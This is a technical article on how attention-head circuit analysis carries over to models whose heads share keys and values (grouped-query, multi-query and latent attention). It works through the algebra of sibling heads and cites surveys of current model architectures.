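# Analysing the circuits of attention heads that share keys and values

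## What attention heads compute and how models came to share keys and values

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), assigns each token a vector, and updates these vectors layer by layer, then predicts the next token. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out what a trained network computes from its weights and activations. A circuit is a set of components that together perform an identifiable task. Much of what researchers in the field know about transformers concerns attention heads, the components that move information between token positions. They developed their methods on models in which each head has its own full set of weights. Few open models released since 2024 have such heads; the rest save memory by having several heads share some of their weights.

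### The residual stream and the two circuits of a head

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual description of attention heads. It starts from the residual stream, a vector of width d at each token position. Every layer reads from this vector through a linear map and adds its result back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the token's original embedding and everything earlier layers have added. Heads work with much narrower vectors, often 64 or 128 numbers, while the stream has hundreds in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. A head therefore reads from one small subspace of the stream and writes to another. Whether two heads interact depends largely on whether the subspace one writes to overlaps the subspace the other reads from.

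A head has four matrices. The query, key and value maps W_Q, W_K and W_V have shape d_h × d, where d_h is the head width, and the output map W_O has shape d × d_h. For position i, the head computes a query W_Q x_i from the residual vector x_i. It also computes a key W_K x_j and a value W_V x_j for each position j up to i. The attention score is the dot product of query and key, divided by √d_h. Softmax turns the scores for position i into positive weights A_ij that sum to one, called the attention pattern. The head then averages the values with these weights, multiplies the result by W_O and adds it to the residual stream at position i.

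Elhage and colleagues multiplied the matrices out, which leaves two products:

W_QK = W_Q^T W_K, with score_ij = x_i^T W_QK x_j / √d_h

W_OV = W_O W_V, with output_i = Σ_j A_ij W_OV x_j

The first, the QK circuit, takes two residual vectors and returns one number, which determines how strongly position i attends to position j. The second, the OV circuit, is a linear map from the residual stream to itself that determines what the head writes when it attends to a position. Both are d × d matrices of rank at most d_h. In the small models that Elhage and colleagues typically used, with twelve heads of width 64 and d = 768, each product has 589,824 entries but comes from only 98,304 weights. Running a model with the multiplied-out matrices would waste computation, but they are useful for analysis because they show how a head acts on the stream without the intermediate queries, keys and values.

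The split also separates where a head attends from what it moves, which are easy to conflate when reading a plot of attention weights. Elhage and colleagues make the separation exact with a thought experiment in which an attention-only model is run once to record all its attention patterns, then run again with the patterns fixed at those values. In the second run, the outputs are a linear function of the input tokens, and the OV circuits alone determine that function.

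Textbooks describe attention as concatenating the results of all heads and multiplying them by one large output matrix. Splitting that matrix into one block per head, applying each block to its head's result and summing the outputs gives the same answer, which is why heads are called "independent". Each head computes its own attention pattern from its own query and key maps, moves information with its own value and output maps, and adds the result to the residual stream in parallel with the others. "Independent" describes the heads' weights and does not imply that the heads have separate functions. Elhage and colleagues warn that a head may have a weight of zero for some pair of tokens because another head already handles that pair.

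They analysed models without MLP layers, the blocks that process each position separately and hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. They also set aside layer normalisation, which rescales the residual vector before it enters a layer. Most of that operation can be folded into the neighbouring weights, but a scale factor that varies by position remains, which makes it hard to compare the sizes of paths through different layers.

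The formula for the score has no term for position. The commonest way to supply one today is rotary position embedding (RoPE), which *Translution* (2025) credits to the RoFormer model of Su and colleagues. RoPE divides the d_h coordinates of each query and key into pairs and rotates every pair by an angle that grows in proportion to the token's position, at a different rate for each pair. *Higher-Dimensional Rotary Position Embedding* (2026) notes that the rotation leaves the length of the vectors unchanged. When the model takes the dot product, the two rotations partly cancel and only the distance between the positions survives:

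score_ij = x_i^T W_Q^T R_(j−i) W_K x_j / √d_h

Here R_n is the matrix that rotates the first pair by nθ_1, the second by nθ_2, and so on. A head with RoPE therefore has a separate QK matrix for each distance, and W_Q^T W_K is the matrix for distance zero. The OV circuit does not change, since RoPE does not rotate the values.

### Induction heads and the indirect-object task

The best-known circuit in this literature is the induction head. When token A is followed by B and A appears again later in the text, an induction head at the second A attends to the earlier B and raises the probability that B comes next. The simplest version uses two heads in successive layers. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and writes that token's identity into the residual stream. The induction head builds its keys from this information, so the key at B's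 position encodes that the preceding token was A, and the query at the second A matches it. The induction head's OV circuit then copies B. Elhage and colleagues call the link between the two heads K-composition, because the first head's output enters through the second head's key map. Q-composition and V-composition are the same kind of link through the query and value maps. Analysts can estimate the strength of each link from the weights alone.

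Elhage and colleagues tested their two-layer model on random tokens repeated three times. The induction heads still attended to the right places, even though the statistics of ordinary text could not help with such a sequence. Larger models often have more elaborate induction heads, for instance with keys that also draw on tokens further back. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) concedes that the first account was vague about whether "induction head" meant a behaviour or a mechanism. It also argues more broadly that these heads play a major part in language models' general ability to learn from their context.

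The other standard case is indirect object identification. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, does this and found a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven classes. The two classes that matter most for later work are name-mover heads, which produce the right name, and S-inhibition heads, which suppress the name of the subject. The task suits this kind of research because the answer is a single token and researchers can vary the prompts in controlled ways. The model also fails often enough to be interesting; *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports a run with 79.7% accuracy. Wang and colleagues checked their circuit for faithfulness, completeness and minimality, and concluded that the checks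 supported it but also exposed gaps.

GPT-2 small and the toy models in which Elhage and colleagues found induction heads both use the older architecture, in which every head has its own key and value maps.

### Ablation and patching

A head's weights show what it can do. To find out whether a model relies on the head for a given text, researchers intervene while the model runs. Ablation removes a component's activation, either by setting it to zero or by replacing it with an uninformative value, such as the component's average over many texts. The choice matters because a vector of zeros may be unlike anything that later layers normally receive. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) had language models learn artificial token sequences from context, then zeroed the outputs of all induction heads. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters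 fell to chance, while the one with 3 billion did much worse than before but stayed above chance. Zeroing an equal number of randomly chosen other heads did little or no harm, which ties the loss to induction heads in particular.

Patching replaces an activation with the one that the same component produced on a different input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists causal tracing and resample ablation among its other names, so the boundary between patching and ablation is loose in practice. Suppose one prompt has John giving the drink and a second has Mary giving it, so the right answers are "Mary" and "John". An analyst records a head's output on the first prompt and inserts it into the run on the second. If the prediction swings towards "Mary", that output was sufficient, in this setting, to carry the relevant information. Patching from a corrupted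 prompt into the run on an intact one tests whether the output is necessary, by checking whether the model loses the right answer. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) draws the same distinction between the two directions.

Both techniques depend on changing one component by itself. This is simple for a head's output in any architecture, but not for keys and values that several heads share.

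### Why designers began to share keys and values

A language model generates text one token at a time. For each new token, the model uses that token's query with the keys and values of all earlier tokens. These keys and values do not change, so the software stores them in a KV cache instead of recomputing them. The cache grows with every token, and the processor has to load all of it from memory at each step.

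Shazeer (2019), in *Fast Transformer Decoding*, calculated that for n generated tokens, a batch of b texts and width d, the ratio of memory traffic to arithmetic is of the order n/d + 1/b. Modern chips can have a hundred times more capacity for arithmetic than for memory traffic, so the ratio has to stay far below one. A larger batch shrinks the second term but not the first, because each text has its own keys and values.

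Shazeer's remedy was multi-query attention (MQA). Each head keeps its own query and output maps, but all heads in a layer share one key map and one value map. The layer therefore has H query heads and one KV head, whereas ordinary multi-head attention (MHA) has H of each. Sharing the maps divides the problematic term n/d by H.

In a translation model with eight heads per layer, sharing one KV head among all eight query heads cut the decoder's time per token from 46 to 3.8 microseconds. Quality hardly changed, with the development-set score on BLEU, which compares a translation with a human one, falling from 26.7 to 26.5. Shazeer also trained models that reached the same cache size by using fewer or narrower heads, each with its own keys and values. A single head of width 128 scored 25.8, two heads of width 64 scored 26.2, and eight heads of width 16 scored 25.8. All the variants had the same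 total number of parameters. At a fixed cache size, then, eight full-width query heads sharing one KV head scored higher than fewer or narrower complete heads. These were small models and the margins are modest, but language models trained in the same study showed the same ordering.

Training with MQA could be unstable in larger models. In *GQA*, Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023) trained several MQA versions of T5-Large, a Google text model, from scratch. All of them had frequent loss spikes during training and diverged when fine-tuned on tasks with long inputs. Their alternative, grouped-query attention (GQA), divides the H query heads into G groups and gives each group one KV head, so each KV head serves m = H/G query heads. GQA is equivalent to MQA when G = 1 and to MHA when G = H. Query heads in the same group are siblings.

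In a layer with 32 query heads of width 128, MHA adds 2 × 32 × 128 = 8,192 numbers to the cache for each token, counting both keys and values. GQA with eight groups adds 2,048, and MQA adds 256. If the model has 32 such layers and stores each number in two bytes, a text of 131,072 tokens needs 64 GiB of cache under MHA, 16 GiB under GQA and 2 GiB under MQA.

Ainslie and colleagues also showed how to convert an existing MHA model. For each group they averaged the key matrices of its heads into one, did the same with the value matrices, and then continued training for 5% of the original number of steps. Averaging worked better than keeping one head's matrices or starting again from random ones. Applied to the decoder of T5-XXL, the recipe gave these results:

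| Version of T5-XXL | Time per sample | Average score on seven datasets |
|---|---|---|
| MHA | 1.51 s | 47.2 |
| GQA, 8 groups | 0.28 s | 47.1 |
| MQA | 0.24 s | 46.6 |

Before conversion, each query map was trained with its own head's keys, but afterwards it is used with the average of its group's keys. Ainslie and colleagues measured speed and task scores, and a near-equal score does not establish that the same heads still do the same jobs. An analyst who has studied the MHA version of a model therefore cannot assume that its heads have the same roles in the converted one. Ainslie and colleagues also did not compare conversion with training a GQA model from the start, so their results do not show how much the two kinds of model differ internally.

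DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention (MLA) in 2024. MLA compresses each token's residual vector into one short vector, the KV latent, and computes every head's values and the content-dependent part of its keys from that latent. The cache then needs to hold only the latent and one small rotary key, which encodes position with RoPE and is shared by all heads in the layer (*GQLA*, 2026).

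### What current models use

Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, catalogued 59 model releases up to 22 September 2026, mostly from technical reports, model cards and published configurations. They chose the releases by judgement, so the counts describe their list and not the market. Six well-known families show how far designs have drifted apart:

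| Family | Earlier release | Recent release |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3 (December 2024): MLA | V4.1-Flash (September 2026): compressed attention (CSA2) with a sliding window |
| Kimi | K2 (July 2025): MLA | K3 (July 2026): MLA in one layer of four, recurrent layers elsewhere |
| GLM | GLM-4 (June 2024): GQA | GLM-5.3 (August 2026): MLA with sparse selection of tokens |
| Qwen | Qwen3 (May 2025): GQA | Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B (August 2026): GQA in one layer of four, recurrent layers elsewhere |
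| Gemma | Gemma 3 (March 2025): five local layers to one global | Gemma 4 (July 2026): four or five sliding-window layers to one global |
| Mistral | Small 3.1 (March 2025): GQA | Medium 3.5 (April 2026): GQA |

The entries for Gemma describe how far back a layer can attend, which is separate from how many KV heads it has. MiMo-V2.6-Pro, from September 2026, uses GQA within a sliding window in 60 of its layers and over the whole text in 10. Sparse selection, as in GLM-5.3, also restricts which positions enter the softmax. The head still has query, key, value and output maps, so its circuits still exist.

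Recurrent layers depart further from standard attention. They compress the past into a state of fixed size and keep no separate entry for each token, so they have no attention pattern of the usual kind for a QK circuit to explain. In Kimi K3 and the large Qwen3.8 model, the methods for attention heads apply directly to about a quarter of the layers. Models that mix recurrent and attention layers are becoming common. Tan and colleagues class 17 of the 27 releases they cover from 2026 as hybrids of some sort, against none of the six from 2022 and 2023. Even so, all eleven high-scoring open models they compared in September 2026 keep some form of attention over individual tokens. Four of those models are described as using GQA and two as using MLA.

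Some models now also share parts of the attention computation across layers. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash reuses some keys and values from one layer in later ones, so changing a cached key can affect heads in several layers. GLM-5.3 reuses only the choice of which tokens to attend to across layers.

How many query heads depend on one KV head varies a good deal. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) gives the figures for Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, a small GQA model, which can stand beside the models of Elhage and colleagues and of Shazeer:

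| Model | Query heads per layer (H) | KV heads per layer (G) | Query heads per KV head (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy models of Elhage and colleagues (typical) | 12 | 12 | 1 |
| Shazeer's translation model, MHA | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| Shazeer's translation model, MQA | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, GQA | 14 | 2 | 7 |

*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* applies formulas made for MHA to the Qwen2 model by repeating each shared key and value matrix once for every query head that uses it. Each of the fourteen heads in a layer then has a complete set of matrices, so the formulas work unchanged. But the fourteen heads still have only two different key maps and two different value maps.

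## Writing out the circuits of heads that share one key map and one value map

Repeating the shared matrices gives every head correct circuits, but it hides the factor that sibling heads' circuits share. That factor limits how much the heads can differ, and the limits follow from the definitions in a few lines of algebra.

### From a head's number to its circuits

An analyst first has to know which KV head a query head uses. *HydraHead* (2026) writes this assignment as a function g(h) from query heads to groups. In practice the function depends on the order in which the software lays out the heads. The documentation of one library for interpretability research, TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.components.grouped_query_attention*, describes one stored key matrix and one stored value matrix per KV head. The library expands keys and values to one per query head with PyTorch's repeat_interleave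 function, which puts the m copies of each KV head side by side. With heads numbered from zero,

g(h) = ⌊h/m⌋

A program that repeated the whole list of KV heads m times would instead give g(h) = h mod G. An analyst can check which mapping a program uses by comparing the expanded key matrices, which are identical for heads that share a KV head.

Model files often hold one large matrix for all the queries of a layer, one for the keys, one for the values and one for the output. The query matrix then consists of H blocks of width d_h, and so does the output matrix. The key and value matrices have only G blocks each. Head h takes block h of the query and output matrices and block g(h) of the other two, and its circuits are

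W_QK^h = (W_Q^h)^T W_K^g(h)

W_OV^h = W_O^h W_V^g(h)

The QK and OV circuits are both d × d matrices of rank at most d_h, as in MHA. TransformerLens stores its query, key and value maps with the residual dimension first, as d × d_h matrices that multiply row vectors. In that layout the circuits are W_Q W_K^T and W_V W_O, and the OV circuit is the transpose of the one above. Mixing up the two layouts swaps the directions a head reads with those it writes.

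Bias terms and normalisation also affect the formulas. Where the maps have bias terms, Elhage and colleagues absorb them by giving the residual vector an extra coordinate that always equals one. Some models also normalise queries and keys before taking the dot product, a step included in TransformerLens' source code (*Coverage for transformer_lens/components/grouped_query_attention.py*). W_QK^h then gives the score only up to one factor that depends on the query position and another that depends on the key position. The key factor is the same for all siblings because they use the same key.

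Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, has 16 query heads and 8 KV heads per layer, so each KV head serves two query heads. *A Circuit for Plural Reference* (Dang, Nouwen and Poesio, 2026) studies how the model continues sentences such as "When John saw Mary and her sister, he waved at", where "them" and "her" are both possible. Patching showed that heads 12 and 13 of layer 23 had the strongest effect on the choice. With contiguous numbering, these heads are siblings that share KV head 6, since ⌊12/2⌋ = ⌊13/2⌋ = 6. Each has its own QK circuit and OV circuit, but they share one key map and one value map.

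### What siblings share and what each head keeps

In the QK circuit, the siblings share the key map. The model computes one key k_j = W_K^g x_j for position j, and each sibling's score for that position is the dot product of its own query with this key. All m scores therefore depend on the same d_h numbers. If W_K^g maps a direction of the residual stream to zero, adding that direction to x_j changes no sibling's score for position j. This also holds with RoPE, which rotates the key after W_K^g has produced it. In MHA, the same m heads would have m key maps and could together respond to up to m × d_h directions.

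Each head still has its own query map W_Q^h, so the heads can respond to different directions at the position they attend from. One head's queries can match keys that mark a name while another's match keys that mark a verb, as long as the shared key encodes both properties. Their attention patterns can therefore be entirely different.

The OV circuit similarly has a shared part and a part specific to each head. The heads in group g all use the same value v_j = W_V^g x_j, so none of their OV circuits can read a direction that W_V^g maps to zero. Each head has its own output map W_O^h, so the heads can write to different subspaces.

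The kernel of W_OV^h contains the kernel of W_V^g and could be larger, because W_O^h might discard part of the value. The two kernels are equal when W_O^h has full column rank, meaning that it sends no nonzero value to zero. Feng and Li (2026) checked this in *Scaled Idempotence in Transformer Attention* for 7,304 heads in nine models, seven of which use GQA. All 14,608 output and value factors had full column rank to numerical precision. In those models, siblings therefore have the same OV read subspace and the same kernel.

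A head can have full rank and still pass on some parts of the value much more strongly than others. In the most uneven factor that Feng and Li found, the smallest singular value was 0.00026 of the largest, so the map shrinks some directions to almost nothing relative to others. Suppose the value has 128 coordinates, of which the first 64 encode a word's number and the rest its gender. One sibling's output map could amplify the first half and nearly suppress the second, while another's does the opposite. The two heads would then pass on different features although they share a value map. But they cannot extract features through different value maps, so everything that any sibling passes on has to fit into the same d_h coordinates.

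*Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) argues that GQA makes attention heads easier to analyse because it leaves fewer key-value pairs to examine. Two of the vision-language models it studies, LLaVA-OneVision-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, have 28 query heads and 4 KV heads per layer, and a third has 32 and 8. In the first two, GQA does reduce the work of studying the stored keys and values, since each token has 4 values per layer to inspect instead of the 28 it would have under MHA. But each layer still has 28 attention patterns, 28 QK circuits and 28 OV circuits to analyse, though the circuits are more closely related because they share factors.

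### The group as one head with a variable output matrix

Because siblings all use the same values, their outputs can be added together before anything else happens. Let a_ij^h be the attention weight that head h gives to position j when attending from position i. The total output of group g at position i is

Σ_h W_O^h Σ_j a_ij^h v_j = Σ_j M_ij v_j, with M_ij = Σ_h a_ij^h W_O^h

where h runs over the siblings in the group. An ordinary head multiplies every value by the same output matrix and scales the result by one attention weight. A group also has one value per position, but the matrix that it applies to this value is a mixture of m output matrices, and the proportions vary with i and j. It behaves like a single head whose output matrix depends on the pair of positions.

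In a small example, two sibling heads, A and B, each have width one, and the residual stream has four coordinates. The shared value map reads the first coordinate. Head A writes to the third coordinate and head B to the fourth. Two earlier positions hold the vectors (2, 7, 0, 0) and (5, 1, 0, 0), so their values are 2 and 5. Head A attends to the two positions with weights 0.9 and 0.1, and head B with weights 0.2 and 0.8.

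| | Value | Weight, head A | Weight, head B | Written to coordinates 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.8 and 0.4 |
| Position 2 | 5 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 and 4.0 |
| Total | | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.3 and 4.4 |

The group sends mostly the first position's value to coordinate 3 and mostly the second position's to coordinate 4. The numbers 7 and 1 in the second coordinate have no effect, whatever the two patterns are. Under MHA, head B could have had its own value map that reads them.

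The attention weights do not give the group complete freedom to choose M_ij. With an ordinary softmax, each head's weights for a given i sum to one, so

Σ_j M_ij = Σ_h W_O^h

for every position i. The patterns decide how this fixed total is distributed over the source positions. If all the positions that the siblings attend to have the same value v, the group writes (Σ_h W_O^h) v and the differences between the patterns have no effect. Two siblings with visibly different attention plots may thus contribute exactly what two heads with one common pattern would.

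Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) published the corresponding identity for MHA in *Attention as a Hypernetwork*. They group the terms of a whole attention layer by pairs of positions and obtain, for each pair, the linear map Σ_h a_ij^h W_O^h W_V^h. The layer is then a network whose weights another network generates for each pair from that pair's H attention weights. In MHA, these attention weights affect both what the layer reads and what it writes. When the heads share a value map, W_V^g factors out of the sum, and only the output part varies with the attention weights.

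Schug and colleagues also tested whether the list of weights is informative in trained models. They had small transformers infer fuzzy-logic functions, each a combination of several terms, from examples in the context. A simple classifier given the weight that the last token placed on itself in each head could tell which terms made up the function, even for combinations that the transformers had not met in training. This result is a reason to look at the weights of several heads together rather than one plot at a time. But the heads in this experiment had separate value maps, so it is unknown whether the weights within a single group of siblings carry similar information.

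### When siblings merge into one head

Suppose two siblings have identical attention patterns, a_ij. Their joint output is

Σ_j a_ij (W_O^1 + W_O^2) W_V^g x_j

This equals the output of one head with the same value map and the output map W_O^1 + W_O^2. That head's OV circuit has rank at most d_h. Replacing the two heads with this one would not change the model's output.

When two MHA heads have identical attention patterns, their OV circuits sum to W_O^1 W_V^1 + W_O^2 W_V^2, whose rank can reach 2d_h. The pair acts like a single head of double width, reading up to twice as many directions as either head alone, so in general it cannot be merged into one head of the original size. Two MHA heads with the same pattern may therefore be complementary halves of a wider head, while in GQA a second head that shares the value map reads no additional directions.

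Patterns in real models are at best nearly identical. Write ā_ij for the average of the two siblings' weights and δ_ij for the first weight minus the second. The joint output then splits exactly into two parts:

Σ_j ā_ij (W_O^1 + W_O^2) v_j + ½ Σ_j δ_ij (W_O^1 − W_O^2) v_j

The first sum is the output of the merged head, and the second is what having two separate heads adds. The second sum is zero if the patterns are equal, if the output maps are equal, or if the values are the same at all the positions where the patterns differ. An analyst who wants to treat two sibling heads as one can compute the size of the second sum on real text, which is a more direct test than correlating their attention plots.

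We can also infer more from identical patterns when the heads are siblings. Softmax gives two heads the same pattern at position i only if their scores differ by a constant across all j. Siblings share keys, so the difference between their two queries must have the same dot product with every key. If the keys vary in all d_h dimensions, that difference must be zero and the queries are equal. Two MHA heads can have the same pattern with quite different queries because their keys also differ.

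Dang and colleagues averaged the attention patterns of the two heads in Qwen3-1.7B, heads 12 and 13, over their prompts. At the last token, from which the model predicts the pronoun, both heads attend to "Mary" and "her sister". The more a head's attention favours the second entity over the first, the higher the probability of the plural pronoun relative to the singular, with correlations of 0.78 for head 12 and 0.77 for head 13. The heads differ at the word "and", where head 13 attends very strongly back to "Mary".

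Heads 12 and 13 use the same value vector for each entity, which comes from KV head 6. Where their attention weights agree at the last token, they act as one head whose output map is the sum of theirs. Any difference in what they write at that token must come from the remaining differences in attention or from the output maps. Dang and colleagues named both heads Pronoun Selection heads, based on their attention patterns and their effects on the prediction. The shared value map is consistent with the heads doing the same job, but it is equally consistent with the output maps sending the information to separate subspaces for different later uses. Comparing W_O^12 with W_O^13 would help to tell these cases apart.

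Siblings can thus copy the same information to different places, copy it from different positions, or both. If two siblings appear to move unrelated kinds of information, an analyst can check whether their output maps select different parts of a shared value or whether the heads attend to positions whose values encode different things.

### Multi-query attention as the limiting case

In MQA, g(h) is the same for every head, so all heads in a layer are siblings. Head h has the circuits (W_Q^h)^T W_K and W_O^h W_V. The whole layer is one head with a variable output matrix.

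We can illustrate the limits on a layer with Shazeer's translation model, which has a residual width of 1,024 and eight heads of width 128. The middle column shows a hypothetical version with two groups.

| Per attention layer | MHA | GQA, 2 groups | MQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| QK circuits | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| OV circuits | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Key maps | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Value maps | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Key-side directions that can affect any score, at most | 1,024 | 256 | 128 |
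| Directions that the values can read, at most | 1,024 | 256 | 128 |
| Directions that the heads can write to, at most | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1,024 |

Under MHA such a layer could in principle move any feature of a token to another position, but under MQA it can move at most 128 dimensions, although it can still write them anywhere in the stream. These limits apply to a single layer, and the next layer has a different value map and can read other directions. This may partly explain why Shazeer's MQA model translated nearly as well as the MHA one, but it is a guess because Shazeer did not examine the heads.

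The same algebra shows what happens to a circuit when someone converts an MHA model by averaging, the recipe of Ainslie and colleagues. Immediately after conversion, the OV circuit of head h is

W_O^h (1/m) Σ_h' W_V^h' = (1/m) W_O^h W_V^h + (1/m) Σ_(h'≠h) W_O^h W_V^h'

The first term is the head's old circuit, scaled by 1/m. The other terms combine the head's output map with value maps it was never trained with. The old circuit's share of the mixture shrinks as groups get larger, and is smallest under MQA, where m = H. Ainslie and colleagues found that a model converted to GQA performed reasonably before further training, while one converted to MQA needed the extra training to be useful. One would expect this order from the formula, but keys are mixed in a similar way, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

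### A regularity in the products of sibling circuits

Feng and Li looked for structure in OV circuits by asking what happens when one multiplies a circuit by itself. They write the circuit of a head as T = OV^T, where O is the output map W_O^h and V^T is the value map W_V^g. In some heads T² is close to αT for a single number α, a property they call scaled idempotence. If O and V have full column rank, it holds exactly when

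V^T O = αI

where I is the identity matrix of size d_h. In words, if the head's own value map were applied to what the head has just written, it would recover the original value multiplied by α.

For two siblings i and j with the same V, the condition on head j has an immediate consequence:

T_i T_j = O_i (V^T O_j) V^T = α_j O_i V^T = α_j T_i

Applying head j's circuit and then head i's gives the same result as applying head i's alone and multiplying by α_j. Only head j has to satisfy the condition, and head i's output map can be anything. In MHA the two heads have different value maps, so the V^T that multiplies O_j is not the one in head j's condition, and the argument fails.

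Few heads have the property to a high degree. Feng and Li measured it with the squared cosine between T² and T, treated as vectors, and called a head strong if it scored at least 0.9. They surveyed all 15,936 heads in six models with 2.8 to 235 billion parameters. The share of strong heads ranged from 3.98% in Qwen2.5-72B to 8.00% in OLMo-2-13B. Two of the models, including OLMo-2-13B, use MHA, so this property of individual heads does not depend on sharing.

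Training appears to produce this result. When Feng and Li paired each output map with the value map of another head or group in the same layer, no pairing scored as high as 0.9, and the median score in every model was below 0.0002. They also scrambled how each circuit connects its read subspace to its write subspace, while preserving both subspaces, the angles between them and the circuit's singular values. Across 7,304 heads, this lowered the median score from 0.336 to about 0.0001. Low rank or overlapping subspaces alone therefore do not explain the result.

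Feng and Li tested the sibling law on seven GQA models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They formed the products of the 406 strong heads with each of their siblings, 1,458 products in all. They estimated α_j once, from head j's own circuit, and measured the share of the squared size of T_i T_j that the prediction α_j T_i accounts for. The median share was between 0.913 and 0.936, depending on the model. When they instead fitted a separate factor to each product, the median factor was between 0.959 and 0.974 times α_j. For heads in the next KV group, which have a different value map, the corresponding figures were 0.013 to 0.053.

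Much of this agreement is guaranteed in advance. If a head satisfied the condition exactly, the law could be proved without measurement. It was unclear whether satisfying the condition approximately would be enough, because a sibling with a very different output map could magnify the error. In these models, this mostly does not happen. The comparison with other groups confirms that the shared value map is responsible, but a near-zero result was expected there because of what mismatched value maps did to the single heads.

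The circuits of strong siblings overlap only partly. Feng and Li found 157 pairs of strong siblings. In the five models with at least ten such pairs, the median squared cosine between the two circuits, each divided by its own α, was between 0.315 and 0.486. Some similarity is unavoidable because the condition fixes, up to the factor α, the part of a strong head's output that falls inside the group's read subspace. The part outside that subspace is unconstrained and can differ between siblings.

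Strong heads with a negative α write a reversed version of what they read. In the three largest models of the survey, between 69% and 76% of strong heads had a negative α. Elhage and colleagues had noticed heads with large negative eigenvalues in W_O W_V that attend mainly to the current token, and suggested that these may delete information from the residual stream. Apart from the effects of layer normalisation, a strong head with α = −1 that attended only to its own position would exactly cancel everything that its value map can read there. But the median size of α among strong heads ranged from roughly 0.03 to 2.5 across models, and Feng and Li did not test for deletion.

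The sibling law describes a product, T_i T_j, that the model never computes in a forward pass. Siblings are in the same layer and read the residual stream before any of them has written to it, so none receives another's output. Feng and Li describe their conclusions as structural. They did check that the single-head property holds on real activations. In four models, applying a strong head's circuit again to its natural output roughly preserved that output's direction, though this calculation is also outside the forward pass. They leave it to future interventions to test whether any prediction depends on the property, so for now the law is a regularity of trained weights that has not been shown to be a mechanism.

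## Writing out the circuits of heads that read a compressed latent vector

In multi-head latent attention (MLA), every head has its own key and value maps, so there are no groups of siblings. These maps all read the token's compressed KV latent instead of the residual stream. Each head's circuits therefore contain an extra matrix on the key and value side, and this matrix is the same for every head in the layer.

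### From the residual stream to keys, values and queries

DeepSeek (2024) sets out the equations in the technical report on its V3 model. Let x_j be the vector that enters the attention layer at position j. The layer first computes the KV latent, and head h then computes the content part of its key and its value from it:

c_j = W_DKV x_j

k_j^h = W_UK^h c_j

v_j^h = W_UV^h c_j

The queries also pass through a latent of their own, which DeepSeek introduced to save memory during training:

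c_i^Q = W_DQ x_i

q_i^h = W_UQ^h c_i^Q

Each head has its own output map W_O^h, and the heads' outputs combine as in any other attention layer. In V3, the residual stream has width 7,168 and each layer has 128 heads.

| Matrix | Shape in DeepSeek-V3 | Number per layer |
|---|---|---|
| W_DKV, down-projection to the KV latent | 512 × 7,168 | 1 |
| W_UK^h, key up-projection | 128 × 512 | 128 |
| W_UV^h, value up-projection | 128 × 512 | 128 |
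| W_DQ, down-projection to the query latent | 1,536 × 7,168 | 1 |
| W_UQ^h, query up-projection | 128 × 1,536 | 128 |
| W_O^h, output map | 7,168 × 128 | 128 |

The name "up-projection" fits only for all the heads together, since the layer turns 512 numbers into 128 keys with 16,384 numbers in total. For a single head, the map goes down from 512 numbers to 128. The name confused McCormick, in *The Inner Workings of Multihead Latent Attention (MLA)*, who at first assumed that the model had to restore the full vector before the heads could use it, when in fact the model never restores it.

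Position enters through the shared rotary key, which has 64 numbers in V3 and is computed directly from x_j. Each head's query has a matching rotary part. The attention score is the sum of a content part, q_i^h · k_j^h, and a rotary part, divided by √(128 + 64). The algebra below covers the content part.

For each token, a layer stores the latent and the rotary key, 576 numbers in all. An MHA layer with the same heads would store 32,768. McCormick calculates that such an MHA model would need a cache of about 488 GB for a text of 128K tokens. By the same calculation, MLA needs under 9 GB.

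The compression affects only what the heads read. Geens and Verhelst (2025), in *Hardware-Centric Analysis of DeepSeek's Multi-Head Latent Attention*, count 174 million weights in one attention layer of V3, excluding the rotary parts, compared with 470 million for MHA with the same widths. The output maps hold 117 million of the 174 million, the same number as in MHA.

An analyst has to extract one head's matrices from larger ones. *Anatomy of an LLM*, a walkthrough of DeepSeek's code, shows how they are packed. A matrix called wkv_a produces both the latent and the unrotated rotary key, so its first 512 output coordinates belong to W_DKV and its last 64 to the rotary key. A second matrix, wkv_b, holds all the key and value up-projections. Its output is arranged by head, with 128 key coordinates followed by 128 value coordinates for each. Treating the first half of wkv_b as keys and the second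 half as values would therefore mix up the maps of different heads.

### Moving the up-projections into the query and output maps

The content score can be computed without ever forming a key. Substituting the definition of k_j^h and regrouping gives

(q_i^h)^T k_j^h = (q_i^h)^T W_UK^h c_j = ((W_UK^h)^T q_i^h)^T c_j

The vector (W_UK^h)^T q_i^h is the absorbed query. It has 512 numbers, and its dot product with the latent is the content score. McCormick reaches the same result from the QK circuit of Elhage and colleagues. If the score depends on the query and key maps only through their product, one can apply both maps at the query position and leave the key side unchanged.

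The value up-projection moves in the opposite direction, into the output map. It does not depend on the position j, so it can come out of the sum:

W_O^h Σ_j a_ij^h W_UV^h c_j = (W_O^h W_UV^h) Σ_j a_ij^h c_j

The head now averages the latents themselves and multiplies the average by a 7,168 × 512 matrix. Serret, Cortinovis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods*, write out both steps for the whole layer. They also explain that position needs a separate key because RoPE would put a position-dependent rotation between the query and key maps, so no fixed matrix could replace the two.

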